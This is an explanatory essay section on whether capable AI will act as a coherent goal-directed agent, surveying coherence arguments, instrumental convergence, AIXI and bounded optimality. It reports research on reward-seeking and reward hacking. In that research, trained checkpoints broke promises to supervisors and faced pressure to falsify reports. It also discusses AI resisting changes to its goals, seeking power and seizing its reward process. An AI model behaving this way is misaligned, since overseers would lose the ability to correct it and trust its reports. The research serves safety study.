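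Grace thinks a system that resolves such conflicts will end up much as it was, but less wasteful. If a creature will trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones, with no consistent price, she thinks it is far more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing one exact sequence of trades. Reducing waste matters because a system that sometimes promotes an outcome and sometimes works against it has less effect on the world than one that works consistently in one direction. Similarly, a company with three successive chief executives who disagree about everything will spend much of its effort undoing earlier work. If an AI begins with a rough concern for money, points or clicks, removing its inconsistencies should make it pursue them more effectively.

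So on Grace's account, coherence amplifies a concern for outcomes that a system already partly has. It would not make the twitching robot start wanting things, and she says coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a system that has nothing like preferences. She also agrees with Shah that someone could deliberately build a coherent machine without goals in the ordinary sense, but they still disagree about which machines are likely.

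Grace offers these as plausible hypotheses and doesn't know how strong the pressure is. After hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, humans still make the choices that Allais described. Grace notes that this is weak evidence about machines, because computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans that long, and because some apparent incoherence, such as hypocrisy, may have benefited our ancestors.

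### Systems that can change themselves

According to Shah's summary, Omohundro expects an AI that can modify its own design to want to be rational, to distil its goals into a utility function, and then to protect that function from modification. The reasoning is that the system will judge possible changes to itself by how well they serve its present goals. A version whose decisions don't work against one another would serve those goals better, so the system has a reason to become that version.

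The same reasoning explains why it would then resist changes to its goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the stock example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If someone turns it into an AI that wants as few as possible, the world will probably contain fewer paperclips. The original AI would consider that bad, so by default it has a reason to prevent the change.

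The conclusion depends on which standard the system uses to judge a proposed change. Shah cites fellow AI researcher Daniel Dewey's point about an AI that judges each change by the standard it would have afterwards. Such an AI could rewrite its utility function to give every outcome the highest possible score, and it would judge the rewrite excellent. Researchers call this failure wireheading. An AI that judges changes by its current standard, such as the number of paperclips, has no reason to do this, because the rewrite wouldn't produce more paperclips.

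Omohundro's argument also starts from a system with goals, so it can't explain where the goals come from. Shah makes this point against people who think the argument derives goals from intelligence. Another difficulty is that a badly inconsistent system has no single standard for judging repairs. Bales's AI with circular preferences, for example, had a reason not to build a coherent successor. Grace admits it isn't clear whether an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform, though she guesses such creatures often do.

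The argument is strongest for a system that already has nearly consistent goals, understands its own workings, and has some way to change them. An AI whose developers control all further training may have a reason to reform itself but no way to do so.

### Buyers and competitors

People who choose between AI systems can push them towards pursuing outcomes even when self-correction does not. Grace describes a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. Its preferences are coherent, since a red ball on Tuesday can count as a different thing from a red ball on Wednesday, so it has no internal pressure to change. But suppose it is an AI assistant whose owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the assistant then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. Together they have spent $2 more than they needed to, which gives the owner a reason to fix or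 replace the assistant.

An owner who cares about the balls but not the day therefore favours an AI that ignores the day. This pressure moves the content of an AI's utilities towards whatever its users count as results.

Tarsney expects people to build increasingly goal-directed systems, because an AI that can carry out a complex plan by itself can replace human labour. He describes "language agents", in which a person states an objective, a language model draws up a plan, and software carries it out and updates it as feedback arrives. A customer booking a conference venue through such an agent will prefer one that tries another hotel when the first is full. The customer gains nothing if the agent also has preferences about the hotel industry next year. Commercial pressure is therefore a good reason to expect AIs that competently pursue the outcomes they are assigned, but a much weaker reason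 to expect AIs with standing goals of their own.

Direct competition between AI systems could also push them towards pursuing outcomes, whether or not anyone wants that. Grace suggests that competition would favour systems that consistently value the resources they need to survive, even if they have no other preferences. For example, if two trading programs must pay for their computing time out of their profits, the one that regularly overpays will run out of money sooner. The strength of this pressure depends on how thin the margins are.

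### Learning from a reward

In reinforcement learning, the reward comes from a grader, which may be another model or a program that runs tests. A system trained this way need not adopt the reward as its goal. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

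A system that scores well might have learned a collection of habits, the aim its designers intended, or the aim of satisfying its grader. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes the last of these, reward-seeking, from reward-hacking, which means getting a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. A program trained on a boat-racing game once hacked its reward by steering its boat in circles to collect points, but it had no concept of a reward to seek. A model can also seek reward without hacking it. For example, it might notice that it could cheat on a coding test, conclude that the grader would probably catch it, and write honest code.

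An honest model and a reward-seeking one can write identical code, so they are hard to tell apart by their behaviour in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a method of separating them by changing what a model believes about its grader. The paper is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI.

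The researchers train two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then do the same coding tasks. If the first uses the compact form 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents describe what graders and users like but not how AI models behave, so the copies can't simply imitate behaviour they have read about.

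The grader and the user must have opposing preferences, because in early trials that gave only one party's preferences, models inferred what the others wanted. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a fictional EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style.

To check the method, the team trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it did so for two of the versions, but the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did. The team also measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to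 hack its reward. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another model, reward-hacking training raised the gap only from 2 points to 15.

The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved copies) from a reinforcement learning run that OpenAI used to improve o3's capabilities, without safety training. It tested three aspects of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Testing each conflict in both directions took 36 separately trained models per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three parties grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gaps changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the late checkpoints had not simply become more obedient to authority in general.

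In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned from new documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
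|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. The first set of documents left that rate roughly unchanged, while the second made the model mostly honest. The pattern was similar in a test that put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports. By late in the run, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted.

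The evidence has gaps. On coding style, the increase was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two, and the researchers don't know why. They found that the results weren't explained by late checkpoints absorbing the documents better, or remembering them more often because they reasoned for longer, but they could not rule out some unnoticed difference between the documents about different parties. The experiments also cover mainly coding tasks and a single run by one company. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the work on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after similar training, but the effect did not appear. Reinforcement learning can evidently make a model more sensitive to its grader, but it doesn't always.

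Reward-seeking also only partly fits the rational-agent model. An AI that changes its coding style or breaks a promise because it thinks this will score well is adapting its means to an end, but that end may be only a good score on the current task. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or as a way to protect a longer-term aim, such as avoiding modification, and their measure does not distinguish between the two.

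### Which traits spread in training

Levine writes that a theory able to predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. Several researchers have begun by borrowing from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which George Price devised to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in the average level of a trait as

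change = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is the level of the trait in each individual, w is the individual's number of offspring, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring.

Suppose, as a simplification, that training copies each of a model's attempts in proportion to its reward. The model reasons about the grader in 20% of attempts, which receive an average reward of 1.5, while the rest receive 1. The average reward across all attempts is 1.1, and the covariance between reasoning about the grader and reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08. The share of attempts with this reasoning therefore rises by 0.08 / 1.1, or about 7 percentage points, to 27%. The reasoning spreads because it tends to accompany attempts that score well, even if nobody rewards it directly.

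*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The team checked the framework against several training set-ups. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

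Suppose developers train a system for 1,000 rounds on one task. A trick that works only on that task can be reinforced in every round. If they spread the rounds evenly over 100 tasks, each such trick can be reinforced in only about ten, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards can still be reinforced in all 1,000.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, points to the same conclusion. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. The threshold for dominance is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying the variety of training by about the same factor.

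Reward-seeking is not the only general strategy that could gain an advantage in training. Doing what the user intended also works in every environment where the grader judges correctly. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training would favour, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. One reason is inoculation prompting, in which developers ask or allow the model to exploit the grader during training, so that a model that does so is still following instructions. A model with an aligned motivation may then score nearly as well as a reward-seeking one. If the grader makes mistakes and developers do not take this precaution, a model that aims for whatever the grader rewards has an advantage.

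### Instrumental convergence and power

If a system pursues outcomes, people may be able to predict some of its behaviour without knowing which outcomes it wants. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Its best-known proponents are Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An agent can't make paperclips or fetch coffee once it's destroyed, so it has a reason to survive whichever goal it has. The twitching robot has no such reason, which is why Shah regards instrumental convergence as a claim about goal-directed systems and not about everything that maximises some utility function.

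Tarsney asks whether the claim holds for power, which he takes to be the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes. His agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events to one of a finite number of outcomes (at least three), and it maximises the expected utility of the final outcome. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, he supposes that its utilities are random. The process that generates them favours no outcome in advance, rules out no range of utilities, and has no chance of making the agent indifferent between all the outcomes. One position gives an agent more power than another if it makes a wider range of lotteries over outcomes available.

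Suppose one door leads to a choice between outcomes A and B, and another to a choice between A, B and C. If we ignore ties, there is a one-in-three chance that the agent likes C best, and then it takes the second door. Otherwise it can get its favourite through either door, so it picks a door at random. The probability that it takes the second door is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3.

Tarsney proves that the same tendency holds whenever one position offers every lottery that another does and some more. A random agent is then more likely than not to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, as it might with extra money or computing power, the agent chooses it with probability 1 and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.

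These results cover some of the usual examples. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one that follows if it does nothing from then on. A surviving agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information can't shrink an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore it.

Other philosophers are more sceptical. In a 2024 paper that Tarsney discusses, Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not think that power is one of them. He warns that some definitions of power make the claim true but uninteresting. If power means an ability to pursue your ends effectively without incurring costs, then it is useful because "cost-free abilities are never instrumentally disvaluable". David Thorstad, also writing in 2024, argued that a group of earlier theorems about power-seeking in reinforcement learning do not strongly support worries about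 catastrophe. Tarsney agrees that those theorems make narrow assumptions, such as that the agent maximises a sum of rewards over time. He also notes that both critics find fault with the arguments for convergent power-seeking but do not claim to make a comprehensive case against it.

Gallow's complaint is somewhat persuasive against Tarsney's simplest results, because in real life one option rarely offers everything that another does and more. For example, someone who runs for president gives up a quiet private life, which a random agent might want.

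Tarsney therefore considers a looser comparison, in which a position gives more power if it would contain the other's lotteries after some relabelling of the outcomes. By this standard, a choice between B and C gives more power than A alone. A random agent is at least as likely to pick the more powerful position as the other, but not always more likely, because the extra lotteries may appeal only to agents that would have picked that position anyway. If the position still extends the other in every direction after the relabelling, the agent is again more likely than not to choose it.

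He also proves that this approach cannot be extended to every choice. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving an equal chance of each of the other three. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An easily pleased agent, which assigns utility 0 to one outcome and 1 to the rest, gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. A demanding agent, which assigns 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest, gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which position a random agent is likelier to choose therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common, and we cannot work that out from our ignorance of the agent's goals. So no complete ranking of positions by power can be used to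 predict what such agents will choose.

The prediction is firmer where an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for an expected utility maximiser, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative if future AI systems have a good chance of gaining overwhelming control. It may be relatively uninformative if they have many rivals in a world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and closes off other things an agent might want.

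Even then, an agent can gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would go along with any suggestion. Each therefore has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way.

Two of Tarsney's assumptions limit what his results imply about real AI. He assumes that agents maximise expected utility, although he is sceptical of the exploitation argument for this. He also assumes that they care only about final outcomes, but an agent could also be averse to seeking power, in which case no theorem could guarantee that it would seek any. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so agents might still tend to seek power overall.

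Developers, however, do not choose goals at random. Tarsney allows that training might predictably produce systems whose values disincline them to seek power, or that would use it benignly. Training might also produce goals that make particular kinds of power attractive. For a reward-seeking model, the most useful kind would be control over its own grader, and Højmark and colleagues warn that in the extreme case such a model may try to seize the reward process directly.

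## Choosing well with limited computation

The agents in Tarsney's theorems compare every lottery open to them without using any time or memory, but real machines have limited amounts of both. Some theorists describe the best agent that could exist with unlimited computation, which real systems might approach as they improve. Others ask what a machine with fixed limits should do, and the programs they recommend often don't fit the rational-agent model.

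### A scale with a maximiser at the top

Two computer scientists, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. The agent π is a rule that picks an action, given everything that has happened so far. The environment responds with an observation and a reward, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

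Suppose a guessing game has a complexity of 5 bits and chess has 15 (realistic figures would be much larger). Their weights are 1/32 and 1/32,768. An agent that earns 0.5 in the guessing game and nothing at chess scores about 0.016, while a perfect chess player that can't play the guessing game scores 0.00003. For this reason Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

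The measure is meant to reward good bets, not luck. In one of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and hands one over each time the player says yes, but he will shoot the player for saying yes to the thirteenth. An intelligent player will have learned to say yes by then, while an unintelligent one might miss the pattern, say no and survive.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more trust. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests reward it too. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to the quality of decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The weights also depend on the programming language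 used to measure complexity. Switching languages changes K by at most the length of a program that translates between them. Legg and Hutter expect this length to be small for reasonable languages, but even a 20-bit difference in K can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000. In cycle t it chooses the action aₜ that maximises

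Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ).

The last term, ξ, is the weight AIXI gives to receiving the percepts e₁ to eₘ if it takes the actions a₁ to aₘ. A percept is an observation together with a reward. To get ξ, AIXI adds up the predictions of every environment it considers, weighted by 2^(−K) as before. Environments whose predictions didn't match its past percepts add nothing to the sum. The bracket contains the rewards r from now until the final cycle, m. Each Σ sums over the percepts that might come next, and each "max" assumes AIXI will then take the best action available. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) gives a version with a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

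For example, suppose only two hypotheses fit everything AIXI has seen. Under a 3-bit hypothesis, the left lever of a machine gives a reward of 0.6 and the right lever gives nothing. Under a 5-bit hypothesis, the left lever gives 0.6 and the right lever gives 1. The weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI assigns the first hypothesis a probability of 80%. If it has one pull left, the expected reward is 0.6 for the left lever and 0.2 for the right. If it has m pulls, always pulling left gives 0.6m. Pulling right once would reveal which hypothesis is true, and AIXI could then use the better lever. The expected total is 0.2 + (m − 1)(0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.68m − 0.48, which is more than 0.6m if m is at least 7. AIXI therefore experiments when it has enough time to benefit, without a separate instruction to be curious.

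In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) expects any model of human intelligence to be messy, but thinks ideal rational behaviour captures the essence of intelligence and can be completely formalised. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, places "Universal AI" at the end of a continuum of machine intelligence and calls it "theoretically well understood".

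By this definition, the most intelligent agent is the one that maximises expected reward. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent without a goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but they exclude such agents because nobody could observe their intelligence. The definition also requires little of agents below the maximum, since a system can raise its score by earning more reward in any environment, even through habits that conflict with one another.

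### Why nobody can run AIXI

No program can compute K for every environment. Knowing that a description is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell which of those will finish running. Even knowing K wouldn't help much, because there would still be too many futures to consider. With ten possible actions and ten possible percepts, each cycle has 100 branches, so looking twenty cycles ahead means considering 10⁴⁰ futures.

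Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can even approach AIXI's choices by giving provisional answers that eventually settle on the right one. One obstacle is that two actions may be exactly equally good, and although either would do, it is hard to establish that they are tied. If AIXI's future is unlimited, the original definition adds another obstacle by counting only futures in which the agent survives forever. Both obstacles disappear if we rewrite the definition and let the agent choose any action whose expected reward is within a small margin of the best. A program can approach this version, but an observer couldn't tell when its answer had stopped changing.

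Rougher approximations do run, and Hutter reports that one learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

AIXI's guarantees can also fail when its environment contains another AIXI. AIXI considers every environment that a program can approximate from below, but AIXI itself is not in that class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing a second AIXI may therefore be one that the first does not consider, in which case theorems that assume it has considered the true environment do not apply. A bad choice of programming language can be similarly harmful, because it can make AIXI nearly certain from the start that leaving some routine means never getting reward again. AIXI will then stick to the routine as long as it yields a little reward, and never find out that it was wrong.

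AIXI maximises only reward, which is a problem for alignment. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which Cole Wyeth and Hutter published in December 2025, warns that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it. Their generalisation lets AIXI maximise any continuous utility function over its whole history of actions and percepts. A utility function is continuous if a long enough opening stretch of any history nearly determines that history's utility. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, if pressing a button for the first time in cycle t earns 1 − 1/t, it is always better to wait one more cycle.

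The change also requires deciding how to treat hypotheses that stop making predictions partway through. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 but has an even chance each time of ending the predictions before the reward arrives. The first cycle's reward is weighted by one half, and each later weight is half the previous one. If the end of the predictions means the agent's death, with no further reward, always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3 and always choosing the safe one is worth 1. If it means only ignorance, and the agent fills the gap with the lowest reward on offer, which is 1, the risky policy is worth 4/3 and is better than the safe one.

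So even when its makers choose its utility function, an ideal agent's choices depend on how they interpret the gaps in its beliefs. Because its utilities still concern only what it does and perceives, it would value a convincing video of a clean room as highly as a clean room.

### Good enough, and the best program for the machine

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon objected to models that assume people and firms can deliberate without limit. He studied satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a preset aspiration level and then stopping. Suppose someone selling a house gets one offer a week, equally likely to be anything from $200,000 to $300,000, and each week of waiting costs her $2,000. If she already has an offer of $290,000, another week has a one-in-ten chance of bringing a better one, by $5,000 on average. The expected gain from waiting is $500, less than the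 $2,000 cost, so she should accept the offer she has. Her best aspiration level is $280,000, because at that offer the expected gain from waiting another week equals the cost.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), say that Simon's work describes many real decision-makers but did not yield a general method for designing an agent. They also reject three more demanding standards. A perfectly rational agent maximises expected utility at every instant, which is impossible in any non-trivial environment because finding the best action takes time. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that was best when it started thinking, but a chess program of this kind might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A metalevel rational agent chooses the best amount of thinking for each decision, but working that out can be harder than the decision itself.

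Their alternative is bounded optimality, which means running the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment. Formally, the best program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M,

where M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and E is a set of environments, each with a probability. V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs the program l. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold an enormous but finite number of programs, and at least one of them would get the best expected results in tournament chess. The standard is therefore always achievable, even if nobody knows which program achieves it.

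Suppose a delivery firm's computer plans a van's route while the driver waits, at a cost of 50 cents a minute. It can run one of three programs:

| Program | Planning time | Fuel saved | Saving minus waiting cost | The same on a machine ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick rule | 1 minute | $6 | $5.50 | $5.95 |
| Partial search | 10 minutes | $20 | $15.00 | $19.50 |
| Full search | 60 minutes | $30 | $0 | $27.00 |

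The full search finds the best route but is the worst choice on the slower machine, because its extra 50 minutes cost $25 and save only $10 more in fuel. On the faster machine it is the best choice. Russell and Subramanian prove that when delay has a fixed cost per minute, a machine choosing among rules like these should run the single rule with the highest value after subtracting the cost of time.

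Uncertain deadlines make the best program more complicated. Suppose waiting is free, but the driver will leave at some unknown moment in the next 20 minutes with whatever plan is ready. On the slower machine, the quick rule alone saves an expected 0.95 × $6 = $5.70, and the partial search alone saves 0.5 × $20 = $10. If the machine runs the quick rule first and then the partial search, the driver gets the quick plan if he leaves between minutes 1 and 11 and the better plan if he leaves later. This saves an expected 0.5 × $6 + 0.45 × $20 = $12, so the best program includes the quick rule even though it is the worse choice by itself.

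Russell and Subramanian also show how to build a program that handles an unknown deadline, given a machine four times as fast. It runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. The first of these deadlines that is at least as long as the true one is less than twice as long, and all the runs up to and including it take less than four times the true deadline in total. The faster machine therefore finishes them in time and does at least as well as a machine whose designer knew the deadline in advance.

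### Heuristics in people

The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply similar reasoning to human minds in resource-rational analysis. They start with a task, specify which mental operations are available and how much time and effort each one takes, and work out the strategy that best balances accuracy against time and effort. They then compare people's behavior with that strategy and revise their assumptions if the match is poor.

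Suppose someone chooses between two options by imagining how things might turn out, and each imagined outcome points to the better option 70% of the time. She will be right 70% of the time if she goes by one imagined outcome, 78.4% if she goes by the majority of three, and 83.7% if she goes by the majority of five. If a right answer is worth a dollar and imagining each outcome takes effort worth 5 cents to her, the three strategies earn her 65, 63.4 and 58.7 cents on average, after subtracting the effort. So she should imagine one outcome and act on it. An observer would see her make different choices in identical situations and might call her irrational.

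Resource-rational analysis could make almost any behaviour look optimal if researchers were free to choose which operations are available and how many resources each one uses. Shah raised the same problem about utility functions that can depend on anything. The analysis makes real predictions only if researchers determine resource use independently, for instance by measuring how long each operation takes.

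The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes a bolder claim for heuristics, which are simple decision rules that ignore some of the available information. He argues that when data are scarce, they can beat fuller calculation even if calculating takes no time or effort. He uses the term "ecological rationality" for how well a rule fits the environment where someone uses it. One such rule, take-the-best, compares two options on the most reliable clue that distinguishes them and ignores the rest. In 1999 Gigerenzer and colleagues tested it on 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two cities was larger. Take-the-best was less accurate than multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues, on the cases used to fit them (75% to 77%), but more accurate on new cases (71% to 68%).

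Estimating more quantities creates more chances to mistake noise for a pattern. Suppose a chain of shops knows its average weekly sales per shop and wants to estimate how much each shop's own average differs from that. The true differences have a variance of 4, and the random variation in any one shop from week to week has a variance of 36. If head office treats every shop as average, its expected squared error is 4. If it averages each shop's own figures over n weeks, the error is 36/n, which is 9 after four weeks. Treating every shop as average is therefore more accurate for the first eight weeks, equally accurate at nine, and less accurate after that.

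But an analyst who knew the two variances could beat both methods by combining the general average with each shop's own figures in the right proportions. After four weeks her expected squared error would be (4 × 9) / (4 + 9), or about 2.8. An ideal agent with accurate prior beliefs would calculate this way, and additional data never makes its decisions worse on average. Gigerenzer's results are therefore evidence against methods that use scarce data badly, not against expected utility as an ideal. They still matter in practice, because the variances are often unknown and a simple rule may do less harm than a wrong prior.

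### Whether the rational-agent model survives

Bounded optimality keeps the utility function but puts it outside the agent. Russell and Subramanian describe it as part of the problem the designer has to solve, and say the agent needn't represent it. Expected utility remains the standard for comparing programs, but it no longer describes how the best program chooses, and that program may even have circular preferences.

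Suppose a shopping program chooses between two laptops by buying the faster one if their prices are within $100 of each other and the cheaper one otherwise. Laptop A costs $500, B costs $560 and C costs $620, and each is faster than the one before. The program prefers B to A and C to B, but it prefers A to C because C costs $120 more. Its owner would be $20 better off with C than with A. This pair comes up in one purchase in a thousand and the program gets all other choices right, so the mistake costs an average of 2 cents per purchase. The program is bounded-optimal despite its circular preferences, because the only other program the machine can run makes no mistakes but uses 5 cents' worth of extra computing time on every purchase.

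If a trader notices the cycle and starts offering the program C and A all day, the environment has changed, and the more careful program becomes the better one. This agrees with Bales's view that exploitation pushes AI towards consistency mainly in situations that the AI often meets or that others can profit from. Bounded optimality adds a reason why the pressure might stop there, since an inconsistency is worth keeping if fixing it would hurt the program's overall performance more than leaving it in.

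The standard for beliefs can be relaxed in a similar way. An agent that hasn't worked out all the consequences of what it knows can't have perfectly coherent probabilities about mathematics. Levine describes logical induction, which sets prices on mathematical statements as if they were shares, while a slow process proves more and more of them. The prices may be inconsistent on any given day, but they must not allow unlimited profits to any trader who risks a limited amount and uses a reasonably fast strategy (one that runs in polynomial time). This is weaker than de Finetti's requirement, which ruled out every sure loss.

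Levine also describes active inference, an approach from neuroscience that changes the model more. The agent has to choose its beliefs from a simple family that it can handle, and it uses the member that best approximates the exact answer. Its goals are a probability distribution over what it would like to observe. For example, a creature that "expects" a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. Minimising this kind of surprise is the same as maximising expected utility, where the utility function is the logarithm of the goal distribution. But the agent also values information for its own sake, which replaces the planning that AIXI used to work out when to try the other lever and takes less computation.

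Both approaches preserve the rational-agent model as a standard for measuring limited machines, but neither supports the prediction that capable AI will choose consistently. Training resembles Russell and Subramanian's search over programs in that it keeps whatever works on a particular machine and set of tasks, but training is not guaranteed to find the best program.

In a fixed environment, a fast enough machine could run a perfectly rational program, though even that program's choices could be inconsistent in situations that never arise. But if an AI's environment consists largely of other AIs that are also getting faster, it may never be able to predict them fully, and it will keep needing shortcuts.

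### Whether intelligence has a simple theory

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo described a mindset that he thought lay behind much alignment theory, and called it "realism about rationality". Realists about rationality think that intelligence is more like momentum than evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with a precise equation and prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but biologists can't write a simple equation for it in terms of an organism's basic traits, because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. Realists find it natural to expect an ideal decision theory, and to think that contradictory preferences are bad even when they do no obvious harm. Ngo did not count AIXI as the simple theory they need, for the same reason that he wouldn't call physics a simple theory of biology.

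Ngo's essay grew out of an argument with a friend, who said that any contradiction in Ngo's moral preferences would break his thinking if his mind ran on a vastly larger brain. Ngo replied that a much smarter agent could still be a patchwork, as humans are, and that there may be no single correct way to scale up a mind.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, rejected the contrast. Biologists do have mathematical theories of evolution, she wrote, even though no equation describes a particular animal. Likewise, planetary physics can explain which kinds of continents are possible, though nobody expects a simple formula for the coastline of Africa. A theory of intelligence would cover all possible minds, and the messiness of human minds would be a detail of one kind. She also considered rationality more fundamental than physics in one respect, since we use it to find the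 right physical theory.

Ngo answered that a theory of evolution doesn't help anyone build a better bird. He expected the corresponding theory of intelligence to show, for example, that agents with more computing power do better in new environments, and he thought such results would be of little use for safety. Kosoy thought cryptography was a better comparison. It had once seemed a messy craft, but cryptographers can now trace the security of many different systems to a few well-studied conjectures. She hoped for safety guarantees of the same kind.

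Another commenter objected that algorithms tend to get more complicated as they get better, and gave the example of multiplying large matrices (grids of numbers). The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for n-by-n matrices, and the faster methods are much more complicated. Kosoy saw two possibilities. Mathematicians might be able to find and understand a method that achieves the best possible exponent, along with a proof. Or the methods might get more complicated without limit as they approach the best exponent, in which case there should be an understandable proof of that. She thought either result would count as a theory, and expected the same for intelligence.

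Abram Demski, a researcher on the foundations of agency, distinguished theories that let people build an agent from the ground up from theories that let them predict roughly what an agent will do before they run it. He thought the first kind could be exact but the second would have to be more approximate, since nobody can be sure what a learning system will learn. Kosoy agreed that exact prediction is usually infeasible, because a method that reliably matched a powerful optimiser's output would itself have to be a powerful optimiser or use far more computation. She still hoped to prove particular properties, such as safety guarantees, as programmers can prove things about an algorithm without running it.

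Shah's objection would apply even if such a theory existed. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the debate, reconstructs it in three premises: people can't easily use an imprecise theory to build things two or more levels of abstraction above it, real AI systems are at least two levels above mathematical theories of rationality, and those theories will always be imprecise in this sense. Demski disputed the last premise. The page also questions whether even an exact theory would help with systems built without it. This doubt applies directly to today's AI systems because they are produced by training.

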